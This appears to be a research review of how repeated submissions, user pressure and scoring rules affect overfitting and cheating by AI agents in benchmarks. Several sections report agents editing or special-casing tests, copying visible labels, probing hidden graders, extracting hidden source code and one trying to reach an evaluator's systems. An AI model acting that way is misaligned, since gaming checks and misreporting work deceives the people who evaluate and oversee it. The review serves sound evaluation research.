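Most Kaggle competitors climb the public leaderboard to some extent, but overfit much less than the worst-case theory allows. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions, each with between 1,000 and about 35,000 submissions. Heavy overfitting would have made public scores rise while private scores stalled, but the two rose together in nearly all the competitions.

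In most of the 34 competitions scored by percentage correct, the average gap was within two points in either direction. The researchers looked separately at the top tenth of submissions, where overfitting would do the most harm. In two of the four largest competitions, the public and private scores of these submissions differed by about one point, and the public score was higher in only one of the two.

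Of the five competitions with larger gaps, three had very small test sets, one had data from only seven people, and one did not split its public and private parts at random. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively recommend at least 10,000 test examples. They also question whether limiting the reuse of test sets makes results more reliable. In most of the largest competitions, their statistical tests found more discrepancies than chance would produce, so some overfitting probably occurred, but it was small. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of the platform's first 15 years, also finds that public and private scores generally move in parallel.

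In a competition on Higgs boson data, Lubos Motl's team led the public leaderboard but finished eighth on the private one. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) attributes the drop to overfitting, since the team had said it adjusted parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score.

Small contests are more exposed to this kind of leak. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) describes a competition among people building agents, in which one entry with a high public score lost 18 points on the hidden scenarios, while another rose from 45.45 to 63.64. The last two scores are 5/11 and 7/11 as percentages. If there were only eleven scenarios, a change of 18 points is only two scenarios, and chance could explain much of it.

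Several things may protect ordinary competitors. Many of them submit similar models, and *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) shows that this lets a test set be reused more times, since a model that gives nearly the same answers as an earlier one adds little new information. A large number of possible labels also helps. Feldman and colleagues attacked ImageNet, a test of 50,000 photographs in 1,000 categories, using a model that already did well on it. Their best attack gained only about 3 points from 5,000 submissions.

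Human teams also make few submissions each. Blum and Hardt examined a Kaggle contest in which 200 teams made 1,830 submissions, about nine per team, and found little overfitting. With 3,600 yes/no labels, a team that submitted nine random lists would gain only about 1.6 points from the vote that includes reversed lists, while a single competitor with all 1,830 submissions could gain more than 20. The √(k/n) formula applies to one competitor who sees all the scores, so using a whole contest's total submissions as k overstates how much overfitting the theory predicts.

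### Agents that submit thousands of times

A developer can make thousands of submissions in a single search, and the agents can share every score. There are few cases like this in the record of human submissions. Early experiments with agents have had mixed results. Bertran and colleagues saw no overfitting in searches of up to several hundred rounds. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) found that performance on unseen data was still rising after 72 hours, but warns that more computation could change this.

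How much repeated submissions leak depends on the format of the answers and the ability of the agent, as well as the number of submissions. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) notes that by 2024 the organisers of the ARC Prize, a puzzle contest for AI systems, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. If the answers were yes or no, that would be far more than enough to recover all of them. But an ARC answer is a grid of coloured squares, so a random submission scores practically zero and reveals almost nothing. The scores become useful once an agent has narrowed each puzzle to two or three plausible grids, so a stronger agent can learn more from the same scores.

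The reassuring results from Kaggle also depend on what competitors were trying to do. Feldman and colleagues suspect that a well-intentioned practitioner is unlikely to carry out attacks as sophisticated as theirs by accident. But an agent searching for anything that raises its score may find simpler attacks. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, agents recovered some hidden labels by changing one answer at a time.

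## What agents do when they can submit again

An agent that can submit again has more chances to be right, and it may also work differently after a rejection. The clearest figures on the effect of extra chances alone come from programming contests, because a program has to solve the problem to earn points.

### Fifty submissions and ten thousand

At the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), school students write programs for six hard problems and can earn up to 600 points. Each contestant may submit up to 50 programs per problem. Contestants lose no points for a failed program, but it counts toward the 50.

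OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes how a version of o1 with extra programming training performed under these rules. For each problem, the system wrote many candidate programs and submitted 50 of them, chosen using the contest's sample tests, further tests it had written, and a learned estimate of which programs were best. It scored 213 points, in the 49th percentile. Choosing 50 at random would have earned 156 points on average. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no method of choosing among programs, the model scored 362.14, enough for a gold medal.

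Comparing 156 with 362 isolates the effect of the submission limit, since neither score relied on selecting good candidates. Two hundred times as many submissions more than doubled the score, although the model was no better at programming. Its thousands of candidates included more correct programs, and the official grader identified them. With only 50 submissions, the system had to do some of the selection itself, which added 57 points.

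OpenAI changed the submission limit here and kept the model and the problems the same, which few other studies have done. But the experiment measured scores, not the model's behavior. People had designed the strategy for submitting candidates, so the model didn't have to decide whether a doubtful program was worth sending.

Later models no longer needed the extra submissions. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that an early version of o3 passed the gold threshold on the same six problems with 50 submissions each. OpenAI's entry in the 2025 olympiad had the same submission limit as the students, according to The Decoder, and ranked ahead of all but five of the 330 human contestants. The model in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used its submissions for feedback as well as for points. In each of up to 50 rounds, it wrote 40 new candidates based on the official verdicts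 on its earlier submissions.

By November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra had both scored 100% on Vals AI's *IOI* (2026), which tests agents on three years of olympiad problems without letting them submit during the attempt. Agents get no score feedback, so they have to test their own programs and decide when they are finished. An earlier version of the test included a grading tool, but Vals AI warns that the two sets of results are not comparable, so they can't be used to measure how much the tool helped.

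Extra submissions still help on problems that a model solves only occasionally. At the 2025 world finals of the ICPC, a contest for university teams, an experimental OpenAI model solved the hardest problem, which no human team solved, after nine submissions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*.

Claude Opus 4.7 scored 11.5 points more in the agentic runs of WeirdML than in the regular version of the benchmark, and GPT-5.5 scored 3.3 points more. Repeated submissions don't explain these gains, because the agentic runs count the best of up to five submissions and the regular version also allows five. In the agentic runs, the models could explore the training data, use a graphics processor and test their programs before submitting. They rarely beat the best score that any model had reached on a task, but they came close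 to it much more reliably. Private testing let them discard bad programs without learning anything about the hidden labels.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

Software tests are easier to cheat than an olympiad grader. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often agents cheat by making honest success impossible. It took tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter programming problems, and altered the tests to contradict the written specification. For example, a test might require a prime-checking function to report that 7 is not prime. The agents could read and edit the tests, but the prompt told them to leave the tests alone, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the specification. Any pass therefore meant that the agent had broken its instructions, and the paper calls the share of passes the cheating rate.

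Agents had up to ten submissions and learned after each one which tests had failed. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which the researchers had changed a single expected value, and on 54% of those in which they had added a test that contradicted an existing one. On LiveCodeBench, whose problems are shorter, it cheated on 2.9% of those with one changed value. Some agents rewrote the tests, while others wrote code that treated the tested cases differently.

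Zhong and colleagues also compared these results with runs that allowed only one submission. Averaged over all the models, repeated submissions raised the pass rate on the original, solvable SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on the contradictory tasks from 33% to 38%. The researchers suggest that agents become more likely to cheat after honest attempts have failed.

Most of the cheating therefore occurred even without a second submission. But the comparison probably understates the effect of feedback, because even agents with one submission could see the tests, run their programs in their workspace, and change a failing program before submitting it. Hiding the tests cut the cheating rate to nearly zero but also lowered performance on the solvable tasks.

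Letting agents stop early had a much larger effect on cheating than limiting submissions did. In the main experiment, an agent that reported a faulty test still had to continue for a fixed number of turns. Zhong and colleagues then let agents end the run by submitting a set phrase that asked for human help. GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Performance on solvable tasks dropped by a fairly small amount.

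Taking the exit meant giving up the pass, so an agent concerned only with passing would have ignored it. GPT-5 usually took it. Much of its cheating therefore seems to have depended on a set-up that kept requiring another submission and gave it no way to report honestly. But the exit came with an instruction about when to use it, and that instruction may have mattered as much as the option.

### When a user keeps asking for a higher score

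In a pilot experiment for *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 predict an outcome from census data. The agents could see the correct labels for 200 evaluation examples, while another 200 examples stayed hidden. After each round, the user reported the score on the visible examples and asked for a better one. All ten runs ended with a perfect score on the visible examples, but accuracy on the hidden ones stayed near 81%. GPT-5.4 first exploited the visible labels after 1.4 rounds on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 after 3.6.

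The main experiment, AgentPressureBench, uses 34 machine-learning tasks adapted from Kaggle competitions, involving tables, text or images. Each agent works in a small code repository for up to 30 rounds, and a simulated user responds to the public score after every round. The agent is not penalized for a lower score. Chen and colleagues ran 13 models three times on each task, for 1,326 runs in total. A run counted as exploitative if the agent used the visible labels as a shortcut in at least one round.

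The paper reports 403 exploitative runs, or 30%. Its conclusion gives 462, but the rates for each model family fit the lower figure. GPT-5.4 judged the runs. Human annotators checked a sample of its verdicts and found 15 missed cases and two false alarms, so the true number may be higher.

Agents exploited the labels on every task, but the rate varied widely by model. GPT models did so in 61.0% of their runs and Claude models in 27.3%. GPT-5.4 did so in 97.1% of its runs, and Llama 3.3 70B never did. The GPT models mostly copied the labels into their predictions, while the Claude models mostly trained on them. Only about a tenth of the exploitative rounds involved adjusting settings to raise the public score, the closest behavior here to ordinary hill-climbing. Because the agents could see the labels, they had little need to infer them from scores, let alone try something like the majority-vote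 attack.

GPT models first exploited the labels in round 10 on average, and Claude models in round 12, so many agents evidently worked honestly for several rounds before taking the shortcut. Repeated demands could explain this if they change behaviour. But exploitation would also accumulate over a long run if agents were equally inclined to it in every round, because each round gives them another opportunity.

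To test the effect of pressure, Chen and colleagues changed the tone of the user's messages. For each tone, they ran four of the models, two GPT and two Claude, once on each of three tasks, which gives 12 runs.

| Tone of the messages | Runs with exploitation by round 5 | Average round of first exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 3 of 12 | 19.67 |
| Firm | 7 of 12 | 8.17 |
| Insistent (the default) | 9 of 12 | 4.08 |
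| Abusive | 5 of 12 | 12.17 |

Insistent messages made exploitation start more than 15 rounds earlier than friendly ones did, and the agents' results on the private data were best under the friendly tone. The lower figure for abusive messages reflects a difference of four runs in 12, which could easily be chance.

The researchers then kept the insistent tone and changed the instructions. Under the default wording, all 12 runs were exploitative. A reminder to treat the visible labels as part of a held-out test reduced this to nine, and an explicit ban on using them for training, tuning or prediction reduced it to one. On a task to recognise old Japanese characters, Claude Opus 4.6 read the reminder and decided not to train on the labels, but then copied them into its submission. Its public score was perfect and its private score was 0.01.

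AgentPressureBench also gave agents no action for finishing, as their instructions stated, so an agent that had run out of honest ideas still had to produce another round. Chen and colleagues did not test what agents would do if they could stop.

### Using submissions to study the grader

A rejected program can reveal more than a rejected answer because the grader has to run the program. METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities and risks of AI models, observed this when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. On one task, the model used intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent program.

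The cheating made GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon" almost impossible to estimate. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR usually counts a run with cheating as a failure, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting those runs as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval as wide as 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data.

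METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Counting a cheating run as a failure is too harsh if the model would have solved the task honestly without the shortcut, and counting it as a success assumes that the model always would have. METR did not compare different submission rules, so its results don't show how much of the cheating depended on being able to submit more than once. Extracting the source code, for example, may not have required any extra submissions.

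Researchers at Anthropic saw similar probing in Wen and colleagues' experiment, where some research agents recovered hidden labels by varying their answers. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that looked for ways to train a strong model using a weaker one as its teacher, and a remote server scored each idea. One agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. Another was supposed to have the model predict whether pieces of code worked, but it ran the code instead. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries.

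The methods that Anthropic accepted did not always work elsewhere. After 800 hours of combined work, the agents had closed 97% of the gap between the weak teacher and a strong model trained on correct answers. Their best method closed 94% of the gap on new mathematics tasks but only 47% on new coding tasks, and it made no significant difference when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4. According to Anthropic, the agents tend to exploit opportunities specific to the models and data they are given. Some of the drop in performance may reflect how different the new tasks were rather than overfitting to the score.

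In a later project, agents tried to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in other models, and one run included more than 150 submissions. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.8 search about 1,600 transcripts from the project for attempts to cheat, and it found them in 39 transcripts, or 2.4%. This is far below the 30% in AgentPressureBench, so letting agents resubmit many times evidently need not lead to frequent cheating. However, the conditions were stricter, because a monitoring agent read every proposed method before it ran.

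An agent can also be wrong about the grader. The OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 acted on partly mistaken beliefs about how their scorer would treat them, as Greenblatt found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

### How often agents cheat in ordinary evaluations

ImpossibleBench and AgentPressureBench were designed to provoke shortcuts, so their cheating rates are a poor guide to how common cheating is elsewhere. CAISI's review of its old test records is more informative. Hamin and Edelman report the share of runs in which an agent succeeded by cheating, treating each figure as a lower bound. On Cybench, agents succeeded by finding the answer online in 0.3% of runs. On SWE-bench Verified, they succeeded by looking up later versions of the code in 0.1% of runs and by getting round the tests in 0.2%.

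The highest figure, 4.8%, comes from CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench, in which an agent must use a particular security flaw to produce a specified effect on a server. Some agents produced the effect by other means, such as overloading the server. The grader checks the server continuously, so in practice every action is a free submission. That may have encouraged agents to try whatever might work. But these successes were concentrated in a few tasks with their own loopholes, which could explain the higher rate even if free submissions had no effect.

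Failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. Some models tried to guess the flag in most of their runs on Cybench tasks. On CVE-Bench, agents edited their local copy of the server's code, which had no effect on the real server. On SWE-bench Verified, they edited the tests, which the grader restores before marking the work. CAISI tested different models, with different numbers of runs, on each benchmark, so the rates are a poor guide to which benchmark is most likely to lead agents to cheat.

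AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating attempts by every model the British institute checked. The models were given hacking exercises, and an automated monitor looked for actions that were outside the task or against its rules. In the most striking case, a configuration error made the task impossible. The model kept looking for a way to complete it and eventually tried to reach AISI's own systems from an outside service, which set off a security alert but did no damage. When AISI asked models about their cheating afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time.

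### Wording, pressure, training or the scoring rule

Weak prompt wording is the explanation with the best experimental support. On the contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks, Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% by changing the prompt. The strictest version told the model to stop if it found a flawed test and not to shape its code to fit one. Chen and colleagues' explicit ban had a similar effect. Evaluators do leave such gaps in their prompts. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, its Cybench prompt had not told models that looking up flags online was forbidden, and its CVE-Bench prompt had not told them that they must use the specified flaw.

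But better wording doesn't always help much. On the longer SWE-bench tasks, the strict prompt lowered GPT-5's cheating rate only from 66% to 54%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. When Claude models cheated on the contradictory versions of these tasks, they mainly edited the tests. The prompt had forbidden this in capital letters, so they had not misunderstood an ambiguous rule.

User pressure makes exploitation happen sooner, but agents also cheat without it. They cheat in ImpossibleBench, where the only feedback is automatic reports of failed tests. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a quarter of the runs were exploitative by round 5 even when the user's messages were friendly.

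Training probably accounts for much of the difference between models, since models given the same prompt and scoring rule behaved very differently. AISI found no clear relation between a model's ability and its rate of attempted cheating, and concludes that training methods matter a great deal. Chen and colleagues, however, found a rank correlation of 0.77 between ability and exploitation across their 13 models after five rounds. Their sample includes weak Llama models that hardly ever exploited the labels, which would strengthen the correlation. Neither group changed how a model was trained, so both are inferring a cause from differences between finished models.

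The scoring rule is the explanation with the least direct evidence, because most of these studies didn't change it. METR, CAISI and AISI observed agents under existing rules, and Chen and colleagues varied the messages and instructions. OpenAI varied the number of submissions but looked only at scores. Zhong and colleagues varied that number and also measured cheating, which rose by five points. None of these experiments deducted points for a failed submission.

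The rule was the same for every model, so it cannot explain why GPT-5.4 exploited the labels so much more often than Llama 3.3 70B. It could still be part of the cause of the exploitation, because copying the labels would have gained nothing if the user had asked only about the private score. Measuring its effect would take two groups of runs with the same agent, task and wording, where a failed submission loses points in only one group.

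## Capping and charging for submissions

Several contests already penalize failed submissions, and their rules and results show what penalties can achieve. To make attempts scarce, an evaluator can cap their number, count only the last one, delay feedback or make it less precise, penalize each attempt, or reduce the whole score when many attempts fail.

### Caps, last submissions and slow feedback

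Under a hard cap, each submission uses up a chance that the agent might want later, which rewards testing privately and choosing well among candidates. When OpenAI's o1 system had 50 submissions per problem at the informatics olympiad, choosing them well was worth 57 points. A cap reduces the number of guesses, but an agent gains nothing by saving its last submission, so submitting even a weak guess is never worse than answering "I could not solve this."

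The same cap can also be loose on one task and tight on another. An agent that has traced a bug to four functions can try every repair with five submissions, but if the answer is a four-digit code, five submissions cover only 0.05% of the possibilities.

Counting only the last submission changes little if the grader reports a reliable pass or fail, because the agent stops as soon as it passes. The rule matters more when the reported score is noisy and the agent has to judge whether a high score reflects better work or luck. It also prevents an agent from guaranteeing itself the point on a yes/no question by submitting both answers. However, an agent can lose a good result by submitting one faulty file at the end.

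Slow or vague feedback makes it harder to raise a score through repeated submissions. The Ladder, for example, shows only clear improvements. AICA Challenge's *Evaluation methodology* describes a contest for agents that attack simulated computer networks. The organisers limit and delay submissions and keep the exact scoring weights secret so that contestants focus on the agent's behaviour rather than the formula. But they note that contestants can infer some of the penalties by comparing a sample agent's scores in two scenarios.

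Delaying verdicts limits how often an agent can learn from a result, but not how many submissions it can make. If each verdict takes an hour, a one-day contest allows 24 rounds of learning, but without a cap an agent can submit a thousand candidates in a single round. Delays and vague verdicts also hurt honest debugging, since an engineer needs to know which test failed.

### A fixed price per attempt

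Suppose a benchmark awards 1 point for a solved task and deducts c points for every submission, right or wrong. A submission with probability p of being correct has an expected gain of p − c, so it is worth sending only if p is greater than c. If c is 0.1, an agent should send a repair with a 30% chance of success but not a guess with a 3% chance.

If the chance of passing stays at p on every try, an agent that continues until it passes needs 1/p submissions on average and has an expected score of 1 − c/p points. This score is positive whenever p is greater than c, so the charge sets no limit on the number of attempts. When c is 0.1, an agent with a 30% chance per try makes 3.3 submissions on average and keeps 0.67 points. A charge has an advantage over a cap because it discourages wild guessing without stopping an engineer who has good reasons for each repair.

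However, an agent can also learn from a rejected submission, so guessing is more worthwhile than the first calculation suggests. Take the agent that has traced a bug to four functions and can repair any of them. If the charge is 0.3 points per submission, it should start guessing, even though a single guess with a 25% chance of success would not be worth the charge. By trying the functions in turn, it is certain to succeed within four submissions and needs 2.5 on average. It therefore loses 0.75 points on average to gain 1. The charge would have to exceed 0.4 points to deter it.

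Charging for submissions also fails if a task's score can't fall below zero. An agent with no points on the task then loses nothing by guessing wrong, while a correct guess still earns 0.9 after a charge of 0.1. All three real scoring rules below have a version of this gap.

### Twenty minutes for a rejected program

ICPC university programming contests rank teams by the number of problems they solve and break ties by total time. According to ICPC's *Contest Rules*, the time for a solved problem is the time from the start of the contest to the first accepted program, plus 20 minutes for each program the judges rejected before it. Unsolved problems add no time.

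Suppose one team solves three problems after 40, 90 and 150 minutes without a rejection, for a total of 280 minutes. Another solves the same problems after 35, 80 and 140 minutes but has two programs rejected along the way, which adds 20 minutes each. Its total is 255 + 40 = 295 minutes, so it ranks lower even though it solved every problem faster. A third team that solves four problems after thirty rejections ranks above both because it solved more problems.

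The penalty encourages a team to test before submitting. Suppose a team on its last problem has a program with an 80% chance of being right, and m minutes of checking would be enough to find and fix any fault. Checking first adds m minutes. Submitting first adds nothing if the program is right and 20 + m minutes if it is wrong, for an average of 0.2 × (20 + m) minutes. Checking first is therefore better if it takes less than five minutes. If the program has only a 50% chance of being right, the limit rises to twenty minutes.

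But the penalty gives a team no reason to give up on a problem. ICPC penalizes wrong submissions only on problems that the team eventually solves, so wrong guesses on a problem it never solves add no penalty, and solving one more problem always improves its rank more than saving time does. The OpenAI model that needed nine submissions for the hardest problem of the 2025 world finals would have received 160 penalty minutes for its eight rejections and still received credit for solving it. If a benchmark copied the 20-minute rule but published only the number of solved problems, the penalty would not affect the published score.

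### The accuracy multiplier in the AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, discounted the whole score in the 2025 final of its AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC). Seven teams entered automated systems that searched real software for security flaws and repaired them. A system could earn up to 2 points for an input that triggers a flaw (a "proof of vulnerability") and up to 6 for a patch. These values fell gradually to half by the deadline.

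The official scoring guide, AIxCC (2025), multiplies a system's points on each challenge by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of its submissions on that challenge that were accurate. The organisers wanted to cancel any points a system might gain by brute force and to discourage submissions that would waste software maintainers' time.

Suppose three teams each prove three flaws and immediately patch two of them, so that each has 3 × 2 + 2 × 6 = 18 points from five accurate submissions. The teams differ only in how many inaccurate submissions they sent.

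| Team | Inaccurate submissions | r | Multiplier | Final points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1 | 0.83 | 0.999 | 17.99 |
| Middling | 5 | 0.50 | 0.938 | 16.88 |
| Careless | 20 | 0.20 | 0.590 | 10.63 |

The careless team loses 41% of its points, while the careful team loses almost none for its single error. Under the formula, the first few errors have little effect, although *ATLANTIS* (2025), which describes the winning system, holds that any false submission significantly lowers the overall score. If a team with these five accurate submissions and no errors tries one more patch, a failure lowers its score by about 0.014 points and a success adds 6, so even a patch with a 1% chance of success is worth submitting. After 20 errors, the break-even chance is still only about 5.5%. The multiplier makes flooding the grader a losing strategy, but teams can still gain by submitting many patches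 that will probably fail.

The penalty also has no effect on a challenge the system never solves, because the score is zero either way. But errors before a success lower the score. A system that sends ten bad submissions and then a good proof gets 0.63 points instead of 2.

AIxCC did not count a patch as inaccurate if it applied and built but then broke existing functions, because programmers normally revise patches after seeing such test results and the systems could not always run those tests themselves. Patches that failed to fix any known flaw did count as inaccurate, and AIxCC assessed these only after the deadline. It applied a harsher rule to systems that claimed a proof and a patch belonged together, and deducted the value of the pairing if the claim was wrong.

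*SoK* (2026), a study of the competition, found that most finalists got more than 80% of their proofs and 75% of their patches right. At 75% accuracy, the multiplier lowers a score by less than half a percent. Theori (31.7%) and Fuzzing Brain (23.3%) were much less accurate on patches, mostly because of bursts of invalid submissions on a few challenges, and received the two largest accuracy penalties. Theori still came third with 210.7 points, close behind Trail of Bits (2025), which scored 219.4 and reports accuracy above 90%. Scores varied mostly with whether the systems kept running, so the final is weak evidence about how much careful submission helped.

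### ARC-AGI-3: charging for every action

ARC-AGI-3 penalises every action an agent takes in a game, not just submissions. An agent sees a grid of coloured cells, takes one action at a time, and has to discover the rules and the goal without instructions. The game itself detects a win, so without a penalty an agent could keep trying actions until something worked.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the puzzle contest, saw this happen in a preview competition in summer 2025. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reports that random search could beat some of the games without any reasoning. The winning agent, from Tufa Labs, learned which actions changed the screen and chose among them. It completed 18 levels in 255,964 actions, and in one game it used nearly 350 moves clicking on things that did nothing.

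The preview already scored agents by how many actions they used compared with people. The winner scored 12.58%. Another agent completed 12 levels with 278,158 actions and scored 3.64%, slightly less than an agent that completed one level in 79 actions and often crashed.

For the full benchmark, released in March 2026, the designers also tried to make the games themselves hard to win by luck. According to the foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), they ran random play for up to a million steps and required that it never beat a level after the introductory one. They aimed to give a random player at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning a level. Introductory levels may be easier, and random play has a 1 in 355 chance of winning the first level of one public game.

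An agent's score for a level is (h/a)², where h is the number of actions a person needs and a is the number the agent takes. In ARC Prize's example, a person needs 10 actions, so an agent that takes 20 earns 25% and one that takes 100 earns 1%. Without the square, those agents would earn 50% and 10%, which the designers thought rewarded brute force too much. Later levels carry more weight, and an uncompleted level scores zero.

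Because of the squaring, the first wasted actions lower the score the most. In the same example, an eleventh action lowers the score from 100% to 83%, while a 51st lowers it by less than a fifth of a percentage point. An agent that has already wasted many actions therefore has little reason to become careful. It may even have good reason to continue, since completing a level, even inefficiently, opens the next one. In a game with five levels, the first carries only a fifteenth of the weight, so brute force there loses few points compared with those available in later levels.

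A hard cap closes most of this gap. On the official leaderboard, a run ends when the agent has used five times the human number of actions on a level, so an agent never reaches the 1% in the example. The foundation introduced the cap to save money and considers its effect on scores negligible, because a level completed that slowly would earn at most 4%. But an agent that hits the cap also loses its chance at the later levels, and the 4% figure doesn't include that loss.

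This rule counts only actions that affect the game, not reasoning. Before making a move, an agent may think for as long as it likes, use whatever tools it has, or even build a model of the game and try thousands of moves there. This suits a test of how much an agent learns from each interaction, since a person also plans before moving. But a high score does not show that the agent was quick or cheap to run. The foundation publishes the cost of each run separately.

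### From below 1% to fewer actions than people

When ARC-AGI-3 was released, every leading model scored below 1%. Within six months, GPT-6 Astra scored far higher. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) gives results for two versions of the program around the model. In the standard version, the model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself, and it scored 62.7%. The other version, called the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. With it, the model scored up to 99.9%.

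In a Provider Adapter run that scored 98.6%, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Once a leading model understood a game, it generally played about as efficiently as a person. The designers had expected that efficiency would still separate people from AI because models would need far more exploration, even if they solved a game. The penalty for extra actions still separated brute force from understanding, but no longer people from AI.

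That run used actions efficiently but cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 per game. The foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

In December 2026, Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition for open systems with 72.56% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, whose agents save actions by testing their ideas with short batches of actions and keeping files of confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses. These agents scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard.

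### Objections to the efficiency score

momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, objects that the square punishes performance below the human level "for no reason" and makes the score informative only near that level. The technical report does give a reason, which is that a linear score barely distinguishes near-human play from play that wastes half its actions. But the objection has some force at the low end. An agent that completes the first two of five levels at the human pace scores 20%, and so does one that completes all five with 2.2 times the human's actions. The designers' answer is to look at the scores for each level, which show where the agent fails. The headline number hides this.

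Another complaint concerns the human baseline, which was originally the second-best of about ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice could rule out the shortest solution. ARC Prize acknowledges in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* that the baseline had let luck affect the score, and announced that it would instead use the median player among those who complete the level. It also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that one slow level would no longer spoil the score of an otherwise excellent game. Together the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

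momom2 still considers the new baseline noisy and estimates that an average person would score between 40% and 80%. The estimate comes from reading values off graphs, but some shortfall is likely, because the baseline leaves out players who never finish a level.

The maximum also hides how far a model outperforms people. Astra used about half as many actions as people, but its total score cannot show this, so the foundation had to report it separately. The designers defend the maximum by describing an agent that finds a two-action exploit in a level that takes people 20 actions. Without the maximum, that level would outweigh the rest of the game.

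The dispute with the largest effect on scores was about memory. In July 2026, OpenAI argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* that the official set-up handicapped GPT-5.6 Sol by failing to retain its reasoning. The foundation's original position, shared by the benchmark's designer, François Chollet, was that a generally intelligent system should not need special outside help. The foundation now publishes results both with and without such help. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, criticises the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, since only Astra had the Provider Adapter.

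Memory matters more when a benchmark penalizes each action, because an agent that forgets why it ruled out a move may try it again and incur a second penalty. Such repetition probably explains some of the gap between 62.7% and 99.9%, so the efficiency score measures memory as well as reasoning.

### When attempts should be free

All of these rules treat a failed attempt as a fault, which is wrong for some purposes. Suppose an agent can break into a certain kind of server on 2% of its attempts. If an evaluator awards a point for each success and deducts one for each failure, the agent loses 0.96 points per attempt on average, so it does best by declining. It then scores zero, the same as an agent that has no idea how to break in. But an attacker who runs it 200 times has a 98% chance of breaking in at least once, if the attempts are independent.

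A test of dangerous capability should therefore let the agent fail many times without penalty. Even with ten runs, as in Google DeepMind's hacking exercises, this agent's ability would show up only 18% of the time. Evaluators should also tell the agent that failures carry no penalty, because an agent that expects one may hold back.

The argument depends on the attacker being able to retry. Some systems lock an account after a few wrong passwords, and a defender who notices the first attempt may prevent the second. A realistic test can include these defences and their consequences for the agent. AICA Challenge, for example, deducts points when an active defender detects or blocks the agent. This deduction reflects a risk that the attacker actually faces, while a general penalty for errors would add a risk that doesn't exist.

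Free attempts are also appropriate when a program can reliably check for success. If an agent submits 999 broken proofs of a conjecture and then one that Lean accepts, it has proved the conjecture, provided that the formal statement correctly expresses it. Nobody has to read the failed proofs, and penalising them would lower the score of an agent that produced what its users wanted.

Failed attempts still use computation. Kapoor and colleagues note that the accuracy of AlphaCode, a programming system, rose from nearly 0% to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. They compared complex agents with simple ones on 164 short programming problems. In one simple method, if the model's program failed the example tests, the model was asked again up to five times, with slightly more randomness each time. This method matched the accuracy of the best complex agent, and one of the complex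 agents cost over 50 times as much. They conclude that evaluators must control for cost, because retrying can raise accuracy without scientific advance. Reporting cost beside accuracy does this without penalizing errors, and readers can decide what a success is worth.

### One success or every success

Pass@k measures the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, not the chance that all of them do. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k succeed is pᵏ. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a pass@10 of practically 100%, but it succeeds on all ten attempts only about 35% of the time. Pass@k is useful to an attacker or a mathematician, who needs only one success, but a company that lets an agent issue refunds unattended needs to know how often the agent handles every case correctly.

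Running each task several times shows how consistent an agent is. For example, it can distinguish an agent that always solves the same half of the tasks from one that has an even chance on every task, though both average 50%.

| Agent | Average success | At least one success in 10 | All 10 succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same half | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Even chance on every task | 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

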